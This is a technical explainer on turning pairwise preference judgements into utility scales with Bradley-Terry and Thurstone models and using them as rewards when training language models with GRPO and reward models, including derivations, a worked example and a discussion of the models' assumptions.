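# Fitting a utility scale to pairwise comparisons with Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, and training AI models on it

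## How comparisons become a training signal

Developers often want a language or image model to improve at tasks that have no answer key, such as explaining something clearly or drawing a pleasing picture. One common method is to collect judgements about which of two outputs is better, use them to give each output a score, and train the model to produce outputs with higher scores. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a way to turn pairwise judgements into such scores in 1927, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published theirs in 1952. Chess ratings use the same idea.

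The model being trained is called the *policy* because it is treated as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. An answer may be a text, an image or a long sequence of actions by a software agent. The *judge* is the person or model that compares two answers and picks the better one. The statistical model explains the judge's choices by assuming that each answer has a *latent utility*, a number that nobody observes directly.

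### Why compare instead of rate

Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training language models, shows two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. No test settles which poem is better, whereas a sum can be checked and a program can be run against tests. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that writing ideal responses for the policy to imitate is expensive, that tone and creativity rarely have a single correct form, and that people often find it much easier to choose between two drafts than to write the ideal one.

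The obvious alternative is pointwise rating, in which the judge sees one poem and scores it out of five. The judge then needs a private standard for what a four is, and that standard can drift from poem to poem or differ between judges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) says it used comparisons mainly because people supplied them more consistently than absolute scores. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) argues that when a model judge scores each answer separately, its scores are hard to calibrate against one another because it cannot see the other answers. Coarse scores also produce ties. If three of four poems get a four, the ratings don't show which of the three is best.

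Ratings still have two advantages over comparisons. They require only one judgement per answer, whereas the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. A rating also carries at least some information about whether an answer is good, while a comparison between two dreadful poems only identifies the better one.

### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose the policy receives the goldfish prompt and samples four poems, A to D. These four form a *group*, which means the judge will compare them only with one another. Real groups are larger. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open language model, describes 16 answers per prompt, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes 64.

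Next the judge compares the poems in pairs. Four poems make six pairs, and showing each pair in both orders gives twelve verdicts. Using both orders guards against position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose A beats C and D both times and splits with B, B beats C twice and splits with D, and C beats D twice. A then has five wins, B four, C two and D one.

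The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of answers, and 16 answers make 120 pairs. To avoid judging them all, the Nemotron 3 Nano recipe arranges the answers in a ring and compares each only with its neighbours, which takes 16 comparisons. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) instead describes choosing one answer at random as a pivot and comparing every other answer only with that one.

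The verdicts now have to become utilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that answer *i* beats answer *j* depends only on the gap between their utilities *u*:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

Two poems with equal utilities are equally likely to win, while a gap of 1 gives the higher one about a 73% chance and a gap of 3 about 95%. (The Thurstone model uses a normal curve instead of this formula's logistic one.) Fitting the model means finding the four utilities that make the twelve verdicts most probable. With their average fixed at zero, the utilities of A, B, C and D are about 1.38, 0.66, −0.66 and −1.38, so A should beat D about 94% of the time and beat B about 67% of the time. A and B split their two meetings, but the fit uses all the verdicts, and B's utility is lower because B also lost once to D.

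The utilities then become *advantages*, the signed weights by which an update makes each answer more or less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, computes them like this for a group of *K* answers with rewards *r*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

Here the rewards are the fitted utilities. Their mean is zero and their standard deviation is about 1.08, so the advantages are 1.28, 0.61, −0.61 and −1.28. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the earlier algorithm that GRPO modifies, trains a second network to predict the reward and measures each answer against that prediction. This network is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation. An answer's advantage then depends only on how its reward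 compares with the other rewards in its group. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to learning from reward.

Finally, training adjusts the policy's parameters so that the tokens (words or pieces of words) in A and B become more likely and those in C and D less likely, in proportion to the advantages. GRPO clips the calculation so that a single update gains little from changing any token's probability by a large amount. The standard version also includes a *KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty*, which grows as the policy's distribution over answers moves away from that of a reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning began. This helps because the fitted numbers are imperfect, and a policy that moves far enough from the reference model may produce answers that score well for bad reasons. The penalty is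 optional, and *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a recent recipe that leaves it out. After the update, the policy samples new groups and the cycle starts again.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this loop to train agents that repair software. Each answer is a whole session of searching, editing and testing. The current policy also serves as the judge, and it labels each preference as slight, clear or strong so that the Bradley-Terry fit can give stronger preferences more weight. Executable tests still decide whether a repair passed, and the judge compares only attempts that all passed or all failed. When every attempt in a group fails, the tests give them all the same reward, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. Comparisons can still rank an attempt that found the faulty file above one that never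 came near it.

### A reward model or a fresh scale for each group

The loop above fits a new scale to each group and discards it after the update. Modern deep reinforcement learning first used comparisons differently. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by asking people to compare clips one or two seconds long. Asking a person about everything the agent did would have taken far too much time, so they trained a *reward model*, a network that assigns a number to behaviour. They fitted it so that differences between its numbers predicted people's choices through the Bradley-Terry formula. The agent learned from these numbers rather than directly from people's choices. While the agent acted, people compared pairs of clips of its behaviour, and the reward model was repeatedly refitted to the growing set of choices.

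Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the usual construction for language models, which adds a small output layer to an existing language model so that it produces a single score. Each training example is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer. Training minimises −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected), where σ is the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. Once trained, the network can score new answers to any prompt without a judge.

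In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) distinguish two uses of the same formula, estimation and prediction. Their example of estimation is a public chatbot leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. Each chatbot appears in many comparisons, so the fit only has to summarise its results. A reward model's training data typically has about half as many comparisons as answers, because each answer appears in just one comparison. One comparison is too few to fix an answer's score, so the network has to predict the score from features that the answer shares with others.

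Like the leaderboard, a per-group fit scores only what has been compared and can't predict scores for new answers. It has only a handful of comparisons per answer, whereas the leaderboard has thousands. Its errors come from the judge, the small number of verdicts and the formula itself. A reward model has another source of error, because the policy changes during training and may start to produce answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. *DeepSeekMath* raises this problem and tries retraining the reward model on fresh samples. A per-group fit always scores the policy's current answers, but it needs a judge throughout training. Nemotron 3 Nano trains on 128 prompts per step. Judging every pair of answers to each prompt would take 15,360 comparisons per update, so in practice the judge has to be a model.

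Many working systems mix the two. NVIDIA trained the judge for Nemotron 3 Nano on human preference data and calls it a generative reward model, but it reads two answers at a time, and the recipe averages the scores it gives them without any Bradley-Terry fit. GRPO can use rewards from any source; in *DeepSeekMath* they came from a reward model. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses pairwise data to train a model that reasons in writing about one answer and then scores it alone. This is meant to make computation grow only in proportion to the number of answers and to keep scores comparable from one set of answers to another.

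### No common zero

That second aim responds to a limitation of comparing within groups. Adding ten to the utilities of all four poems changes neither the gaps between them nor the predicted verdicts. Pairwise verdicts therefore determine only the differences between utilities, as Liu and colleagues stress. This does no harm within a group, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

Because the convention sets the average fitted utility to zero for each prompt, utilities can't be compared between prompts. Suppose a second prompt asks for a proof, the policy produces four bad ones, and the twelve verdicts follow the same pattern as the poems'. The fit returns the same four numbers, so the least bad proof gets an advantage of 1.28, the same as the best poem. No one can tell from these numbers that the poems were good and the proofs were hopeless. Developers also need an outside measurement to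 track progress, since the average fitted utility stays at zero throughout training.

Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the differences. In a group with utilities of 0.10, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.10, the judge would prefer the best answer to the worst only 55% of the time. Yet the group's advantages are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, practically the same as the poems'. Some researchers drop the division for this reason. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, in tasks with right and wrong answers, dropping the division gives less weight to prompts on which almost every answer failed and a few succeeded, though these may be the prompts from which the model can learn most.

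A reward model has a milder form of the problem. If the responses in each training pair always share a prompt, the data determine score differences within each prompt, and any relation between scores on different prompts comes from how the network generalises. Sun and colleagues consider pairs drawn from different prompts, which would provide some of the missing information about that relation. The lack of a zero also complicates combining fitted utilities with an absolute reward, such as a test result, because someone has to choose how to weigh one against the other. Wu and colleagues compress the utilities into a range narrow enough that an attempt that passes the tests always receives a higher reward than one that fails.

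### What each kind of evidence can settle

Mathematics can partly answer whether training on comparisons produces better models. A proof establishes what is true of every model and data set that meets its assumptions. For example, scores determined only by their differences have no fixed zero point, and Sun and colleagues prove how fast a reward network's prediction error shrinks as comparisons accumulate. But a proof cannot show that actual judges meet the assumptions, and the first assumption, that each answer has a fixed utility, is open to doubt.

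Researchers can test that link by checking whether a judge repeats its verdict when the answers swap places, whether it agrees with people, and whether it falls into cycles where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) has the same models both compare and score episodes from a simulated landing task, and checks the results against a reward that the simulation computes. Such studies can show which way of asking yields more accurate verdicts, but not how much the extra accuracy helps in training, where a rare error that the policy can exploit may do more damage than many errors it can't.

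In a controlled training experiment, two runs start from the same policy and ideally differ only in the training signal, so a difference in outcome can be traced to that signal. Further controls can narrow the cause. Wu and colleagues include a run with random extra rewards of the same size, to test whether any added variation would work as well as the judge's preferences. The conclusion applies to the models, tasks and training length tested, and it depends on a final benchmark that is itself a stand-in for quality.

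Experiments with a known reward need no stand-in for true quality. The experimenter picks a task whose true score can be computed, hides the score from the policy, and has a program answer the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues did this alongside their human trials, using a synthetic judge that always preferred the clip with more true reward. Because the experimenter can track both the fitted and the true reward throughout training, this is the cleanest way to study over-optimisation, where the fitted reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The weakness is that the artificial judge makes only the mistakes the experimenter built in.

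*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a released model whose training compared all pairs of answers to each prompt. A report like this is good evidence that a method can run at full scale and that engineers thought it worth paying for, but it is weak evidence about what the comparisons contributed. The model also went through other stages of training with other data, and developers seldom train a second model of that size without the comparisons.

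## What the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models assume, and what scale they recover

In the goldfish example, fitting the Bradley-Terry model to twelve verdicts gave the four poems utilities of 1.38, 0.66, −0.66 and −1.38. The distances between these utilities depend on the verdicts, but also heavily on an assumption about how the judge's verdicts vary, and the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models make different assumptions.

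### Thurstone's noisy impressions

Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that people contradict themselves. Someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens several times will sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other. Thurstone concluded that a specimen's apparent quality varies around a typical value, and that the judge picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment.

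Suppose that answer *i* gives the judge an impression drawn from a normal distribution with mean *u*ᵢ, the answer's latent utility, and standard deviation σᵢ. The judge prefers *i* to *j* when the impression of *i* minus the impression of *j* is positive. Thurstone's model treats this difference as normal too, with mean *u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ and variance

$$\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2r\sigma_i\sigma_j$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two impressions. The last term appears because anything that raises both impressions equally cancels out of the difference. The chance that a normal variable is positive depends only on its mean divided by its standard deviation, so

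$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2r\sigma_i\sigma_j}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Thurstone's law is this formula read backwards, from the observed share of wins to the distance between the utilities. If *i* wins 84% of the time, the utilities differ by one standard deviation of the difference, because Φ(1) is about 0.84.

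In this general form the law has too many unknowns. If every pair has its own correlation, there are already as many correlations as observed proportions, before anyone has estimated a utility. Thurstone therefore described five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. Holding the correlation constant makes the problem solvable for five or more specimens. Case V, the simplest, sets the correlation to zero and gives every answer the same standard deviation σ. The variance of the difference is then 2σ², and using σ as the unit of measurement leaves

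$$u_i - u_j = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{ij})$$

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of comparisons that *i* wins against *j*. An answer one unit better than another wins 76% of the time. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with unequal standard deviations to be more useful. Case V is nevertheless what people usually mean by the Thurstone model today.

### Bradley-Terry from a rule about choice

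The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry model in 1929 to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect more than twenty ways of arriving at it. One starts from the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, without reference to noise.

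Suppose the judge can pick the best answer from a full set *T* or from a smaller set *S* within it. Luce's axiom requires that

$$p_S(i) = \frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)}$$

In words, removing some answers leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged. If a judge who sees all four poems picks A half the time and B a quarter of the time, then A must win two thirds of the time when the judge sees only A and B.

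The Bradley-Terry formula follows in two steps. Write *v*ᵢ for *p*_T(*i*) and let *S* contain only *i* and *j*. The axiom then gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{v_i}{v_i + v_j}$$

If we define the utility as *u*ᵢ = log *v*ᵢ and divide the numerator and denominator by *v*ᵢ, the right-hand side becomes 1/(1 + e^−(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ)), which is the formula from the goldfish example.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of two to one and B beats C at three to one, the model predicts that A beats C at six to one, or 86% of the time. The Thurstone model instead uses the normal curve to convert each win rate to a distance and adds the distances, which gives 87% for the same example. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar fits.

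### Bradley-Terry from Gumbel noise

Another derivation keeps Thurstone's noisy impressions and changes only the shape of the noise. Let each impression be *u*ᵢ plus a draw from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. With *v*ᵢ = e^*u*ᵢ, the chance that the impression of answer *i* falls below *x* is exp(−*v*ᵢe^−*x*). To find how often *i* beats *j*, take each possible impression *x* of answer *i*, multiply its density by the chance that *j* makes a weaker impression, and add up the results:

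$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} v_i e^{-x} \exp\left(-(v_i + v_j)e^{-x}\right) dx = \frac{v_i}{v_i + v_j}$$

The integrand is *v*ᵢ/(*v*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ) times a Gumbel density with *v*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ in place of *v*ᵢ. Since a density integrates to 1, the integral equals *v*ᵢ/(*v*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry probability. The noise in each impression is skewed, but the difference between two impressions follows the symmetric logistic distribution.

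W. A. Thompson and J. Singh proposed a psychological motivation for this choice in 1967, which Hamilton and colleagues describe. Suppose an impression is built from many small stimuli. If the judge averages them, the impression is approximately normal and Thurstone's model follows. If the judge responds only to the strongest, the impression usually has a Gumbel distribution and Bradley-Terry follows. It would be hard to establish which of these a person does when reading a poem, and harder still to establish it for a language model.

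Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley showed that Gumbel noise satisfies Luce's axiom for choices from sets of any size. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, examined whether any other noise does, assuming that every answer has independent noise of the same shape. Other distributions, unlikely to be used in practice, also have logistic differences, so they give exactly the same pairwise choice probabilities as Gumbel noise. But if the judge also chooses among three answers, only Gumbel noise satisfies the axiom. Yellott conjectured that three-way choices would determine the type of noise in every such model, but later disproved this with a counterexample that does not affect the result about Gumbel noise.

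Pairwise comparisons can show at most how the difference between two items' random utilities is distributed. Even a perfect Bradley-Terry fit to pairs is therefore no evidence that the judge would obey Luce's axiom when choosing the best of three or more items.

### Where the assumptions fail

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) sets out what Bradley-Terry requires of human annotators. Every answer must have a fixed utility, and the difference between an annotator's biases towards the two answers must be drawn from the same logistic distribution for every prompt, pair and annotator. Real comparisons can break these conditions in several ways.

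Quality may have more than one dimension. *The Measurement of Psychological Value* (Thurstone, 1929) points out that a measurement describes only one attribute of an object, and that counting a table's legs does not completely describe the table. A goldfish poem can be funny, polished or original. A single utility can still represent its quality if the judge always weighs these attributes the same way, because the weighted total is one number. But if the weights depend on the pair, for instance when humour decides between A and B but metre decides between B and C, no single utility for B can explain both verdicts.

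Some answers may also produce noisier impressions than others. In Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, specimen B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time, but the distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B. The larger distance doesn't lead to more wins because impressions of C vary more. A model that assumes equal noise would estimate the two distances as equal.

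Unequal noise can even reverse the order. Suppose a daring poem A makes an average impression of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 3. A safe poem B averages 1.0, and poems C and D each average −1. B, C and D all have a standard deviation of 1. A beats B slightly more than half the time, but A beats C and D only 76% of the time, while B beats them 92% of the time. When every pair meets equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks answers by their total wins, so it puts B above A despite A's higher average. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone later developed a criterion for deciding whether a model of the data must allow unequal noise.

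The two impressions may not be independent, and their correlation can be positive or negative. Thurstone observed that a judge in a generous mood may overrate both specimens, while an unusually fine specimen may make its neighbour look worse. A correlation that is the same for every pair is harmless, because Yellott shows that it is equivalent to adding one shared random amount to every impression, which cancels from every comparison.

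A correlation that varies between pairs distorts the scale. Suppose poems A and A′ are identical except for a typo in A that lowers its quality by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the judge's impressions of the two poems were independent, A′ would win only 53% of the time. But nearly everything that affects the judge's impression of one poem affects the other equally. With a correlation of 0.999, A′ wins 99% of the time, and a fit to that pair alone would greatly overestimate the typo's effect on quality. Fitting also usually treats the verdicts as independent. If the judge misreads poem B once and keeps the misreading, all six of B's verdicts in the goldfish example share the error.

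Luce's axiom includes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two answers stay the same whatever else is available. The economist Gerard Debreu criticized this assumption in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using an example about recorded music. Suppose a listener chooses a Debussy quartet over a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time. Now add a second recording of the same symphony under another conductor, which the listener likes exactly as much as the first. Under Luce's axiom, the quartet's share falls to 43%, just as it would if the new recording were of a different piece that the listener liked equally well. A more natural prediction is that the quartet keeps about 60% and the two symphony recordings split the rest.

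This objection is weaker when the judge compares only two answers at a time. The listener's pairwise preferences, 60% for the quartet against either recording and 50% between the recordings, fit Bradley-Terry exactly. The error appears only when someone uses the fitted utilities to predict a choice among all three. It matters for a judge that reads a whole group of answers and picks the best, especially since a policy often samples several near-copies of the same answer.

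Both models also imply strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock-paper-scissors as the plainest violation. A judge of poems can produce the same cycle by counting the criteria on which each poem is ahead. Suppose the rankings are A, B, C for humour, B, C, A for metre and C, A, B for originality. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two criteria out of three. Bradley-Terry gives the three poems equal utilities, so GRPO has no reward differences between them to train on.

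Fang and colleagues attribute this limitation to the number of free parameters. A group of 16 answers has 120 pairwise probabilities, which the model must reproduce with 15 independent numbers. Bradley-Terry still allows cycles to occur by chance, but Hamilton and colleagues show that it makes the two directions around any cycle equally likely. So if a judge's choices repeatedly cycle in the same direction, that is evidence against the model. Transitivity can also fail without a cycle. If the poem with the typo beats B 60% of the time, the corrected version would beat B about 63% of the time, far below the 99% that strong transitivity requires.

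### What the verdicts determine

Even when every assumption holds, the verdicts don't determine the scale's zero point or its unit, which depends on the judge's noise. Suppose two judges agree about the quality of every poem, but the second judge's impressions are twice as noisy. If the first judge prefers A to D 94% of the time, the second prefers it 80% of the time, and fitting the second judge's verdicts gives half the distance between A and D. A utility gap thus measures the difference in quality relative to the judge's inconsistency. GRPO removes the unit when it divides by the group's standard deviation. If developers drop that division, a noisier judge produces smaller updates, so changing the judge partly amounts to changing the learning rate.

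The spacing between items depends on the curve the model assumes. Yellott discusses the Laplace curve as an alternative to the normal and logistic curves. It has a sharp peak in the middle, and it comes from exponential noise or from a "threshold" model of choice that Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969. The table converts win rates into distances under each curve, with the distance that produces a 75% win rate set to 1.

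| Better answer wins | Normal curve (Thurstone) | Logistic curve (Bradley-Terry) | Laplace curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.90 | 2.00 | 2.32 |
| 99% | 3.45 | 4.18 | 5.64 |
| 99.9% | 4.58 | 6.29 | 8.97 |

The choice between normal and logistic hardly matters for close contests but matters a great deal for one-sided ones, where data seldom show which is right. Yellott notes that all three models fitted Dawkins's extensive pairwise data very well. In the earlier example, Bradley-Terry predicted that A would beat C 86% of the time and Thurstone predicted 87%. A researcher would need about 7,000 verdicts on that one pair to tell those predictions apart with reasonable confidence, even with the other two win rates known exactly, and a training group typically has only one or two verdicts per pair.

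Thurstone recognised this dependence and called the scale an "artificial construct". In the 1927 paper, he defined the scale by spacing the specimens so that impressions of each one are normally distributed. He added that this definition could be tested, because the spacing worked out from one specimen should match the spacing worked out from the others. The normal curve agreed closely with the data then available, but Thurstone suggested trying other curves.

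A noiseless judge's choices reveal only the order of the answers. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats D, then utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 predict every winner correctly, but so do 100, 2, 1 and 0. The Bradley-Terry fit keeps improving as the gaps grow, so the estimated utilities never settle on finite values. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the fit is finite exactly when, for every way of dividing the answers into two sets, each set contains an answer that has beaten one from the other set.

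The goldfish verdicts meet this condition only because the judge split its verdicts on A against B and on B against D. Without those two splits, the order would have been perfect and the distances infinite. In both pairs, the judge changed its verdict when the poems swapped places in the prompt. If position bias caused the splits, the distances measure the judge's bias at least as much as the quality of the poems. Fitting methods can keep the utilities finite by penalising large values, but then the penalty helps to determine the spacing.

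Very one-sided pairs cause a milder version of the same problem for reward models. Sun and colleagues prove a bound on the error in a learned reward difference, and the bound grows as the win probability approaches 0 or 1. They conclude that annotators should compare answers that are fairly close in reward.

### A free constant for every prompt

A reward model trained only on pairs from the same prompt has no common zero across prompts, as a line of algebra shows. Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the network's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and add any amount *c*(*x*) that depends only on the prompt. For two answers to that prompt,

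$$[r(x, y_i) + c(x)] - [r(x, y_j) + c(x)] = r(x, y_i) - r(x, y_j)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only this difference, so it has the same value for every choice of *c*. One version of the network could score all poems around 0 and all proofs around 50, while another did the reverse, and both would fit any set of same-prompt comparisons equally well.

The constant is harmless in GRPO, or when a developer picks the best of several answers to one prompt, but it matters if the developer discards every answer below a fixed score or compares average scores on two sets of prompts. The unit can also vary between prompts. If the judge is more consistent about proofs than about poems, the same difference in quality produces a larger difference in score for proofs.

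Comparisons between answers to different prompts could fix the constants relative to one another. To test such comparisons, Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model in place of human annotators and collected 40,000 comparisons, either between answers to the same prompt or between randomly chosen prompt-answer pairs. They then trained new reward models on these labels and used each one to pick the best of 500 answers to a prompt. Models trained on cross-prompt comparisons picked better answers. Their advantage was largest when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality and shrank when the answers differed widely. When the answers were similar, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, which qualifies the advice to compare answers that are close in reward.

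These results provide little evidence about whether cross-prompt comparisons supply a common zero. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change which answer scores highest, so the improvement must have come from better ranking within prompts, probably because random pairs offered clearer contrasts. The labels are also a weak guide to how people would judge these pairs. If the annotating model had learned only from same-prompt pairs, its constants were arbitrary, whereas a person asked whether a poem is better than a proof would need some standard for comparing them.

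### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that much of this uncertainty about distances is unimportant. A reward model exists to help find good answers, so it only has to put answers in the right order. Formally, a learned reward *r̂* is order-consistent if, for any two prompt-answer pairs with different true rewards,

$$(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)(r_1 - r_2) > 0$$

This means *r̂* is some increasing function of the true reward *r*. According to the paper, such a function suffices for methods that sample many answers and keep the best, and for contextual bandits, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which no decision affects later ones.

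Bradley-Terry isn't necessary if only the order matters. Sun and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers to predict whether an answer would win its comparison, without showing them the other answer, and used the classifiers' output as the reward. Across more than 12,000 runs with six base models and two data sets, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, especially when many labels were wrong, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% were wrong.

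The accompanying theorem applies only when the learned ordering agrees with more than 85% of the annotators' labels. In the noisiest experiments 38% of the labels were wrong, so the theorem doesn't explain the classifiers' success with such noisy labels. The evidence for that success is purely experimental, and all of it comes from picking the best of 500 answers, because training a separate policy with PPO for each setting would have taken too much compute.

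The argument is sound for that use, because the highest-scoring answer remains the highest after any increasing transformation of the scores. But such a transformation can change a policy update, as the goldfish poems show. Replacing each utility *u* with e^(2*u*) preserves the order but changes the advantages of A, B, C and D from 1.28, 0.61, −0.61 and −1.28 to 1.69, −0.19, −0.73 and −0.76. B is still the second-best poem, but the update now makes it less likely.

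With unlimited training, no KL penalty, and complete freedom to choose an answer for every prompt, the policy could still end up producing A every time under either set of rewards. With a KL penalty, this may no longer hold, because the best policy then trades off reward against distance from the reference model, and the balance depends on the size of the reward gains.

Distances also matter when a policy can't fully control the result. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of choosing between a safe action that is always mediocre and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the risky action succeeds 80% of the time. With utilities of 1 for success, 0.5 for mediocrity and 0 for catastrophe, the risky action averages 0.8 and is the better choice. If catastrophe is worth −10 instead, the order of the three outcomes is unchanged,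 but the risky action's average drops to −1.2 and the safe action is better. Similar trade-offs arise when a language model adopts a bold style that sometimes goes badly wrong, or when an update improves its answers to one prompt at the expense of another.

### Distances from other data

Verdicts show how far apart two utilities are only if we assume a noise curve, so some researchers have looked for direct evidence of how strong each preference is. If a judge strongly prefers A to C and only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C, even though no one has compared them. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, knowing how the utility gaps rank by size is enough to fix all the utilities apart from the zero and the unit. In principle, even a noiseless judge could supply this ranking.

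ResponseRank takes a rough indicator of preference strength, such as how quickly an annotator answered, and uses only the order of its values. It first divides the comparisons into groups within which the indicator should be meaningful, such as all those by one annotator, since some people answer faster than others. It ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest, then trains a reward model to give larger score differences to those ranked higher. Each ranking also has a fixed score difference of zero at the bottom, which pushes the model to score every preferred answer above the rejected one. The ranking loss applies Luce's rule to comparisons instead of answers, so the method still depends on an assumed curve. When a group contains only one comparison, the loss is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss.

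Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on artificial data with known utilities and simulated response times. It matched Bradley-Terry's performance with 61% to 83% of the data, and its predicted distances followed the true ones more closely. Shuffling the response times made it notably worse, which suggests that the timing information produced the gain.

Results with real annotators depended on the indicator. In the MultiPref data set, four people judged each pair of language-model responses. Ranking comparisons by how much the four agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Using annotators' own reports of whether their preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times did poorly, perhaps because they included the time annotators spent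 on ratings and written justifications.

The success of agreement is broadly consistent with Bradley-Terry, because the model infers distance from win probability, and the share of four people who prefer an answer is a small-sample estimate of that probability. The best indicator therefore amounted to collecting more verdicts on each pair, at four times the annotation cost. The weak result for stated strength may also apply to the software-repair agents of Wu and colleagues, whose judge labels preferences as slight, clear or strong, although a model may use such labels more consistently than a crowd of people does.

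Kaufmann and colleagues also trained policies with ResponseRank rewards in four simulated control tasks. The policies generally improved, but with only five runs per setting, the differences were often within the margin of error. The researchers did not train a language-model policy this way, so whether better distances lead to better answers remains untested for this method.

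## Fitting a scale to a small group of answers

Most training recipes have no outside evidence about the distances between answers' utilities, so a group's utilities have to come from its verdicts alone. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, finds the utilities that make those verdicts most probable.

### The likelihood and how to maximise it

Let *w*ᵢⱼ be the number of times answer *i* beat answer *j*. If the verdicts are independent, the logarithm of their joint probability under the Bradley-Terry model is

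$$\ell(u) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \log \sigma(u_i - u_j)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Raising *u*ᵢ makes *i*'s wins more probable and its losses less probable, and the slope gives the balance between the two:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_i} = W_i - \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,\sigma(u_i - u_j)$$

Here *W*ᵢ is the total number of wins for answer *i*, and *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of times the judge compared *i* with *j*. The sum is the expected number of wins under the model, so the slope is observed wins minus expected wins. At the maximum, the two are equal for every answer.

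The course slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* show how much each verdict contributes to this slope. A win the model gave a 95% chance adds 0.05 to the winner's slope, while an upset it gave a 5% chance adds 0.95. Elo ratings, used in chess, take one small step along the slope after each result. That suits a stream of games, but it makes the ratings depend on the order of the results, and fitting a small group of answers in full takes little compute.

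No general formula gives the solution. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, analyses an iterative algorithm that goes back to Zermelo. Write *v*ᵢ = e^*u*ᵢ for an answer's strength. The log-likelihood contains terms of the form log(*v*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ), which tie the strengths together. The algorithm replaces each of these with a straight line that touches it at the current strengths. A logarithm never rises above its tangent, so the new function never exceeds the log-likelihood, and the two are equal at the current strengths. Any step that raises the new function must therefore raise the log-likelihood at least as much. The new function also separates into one piece per answer, and maximising each piece gives the update

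$$v_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}/(v_i + v_j)}$$

This amounts to multiplying each strength by the ratio of the answer's observed wins to its expected wins.

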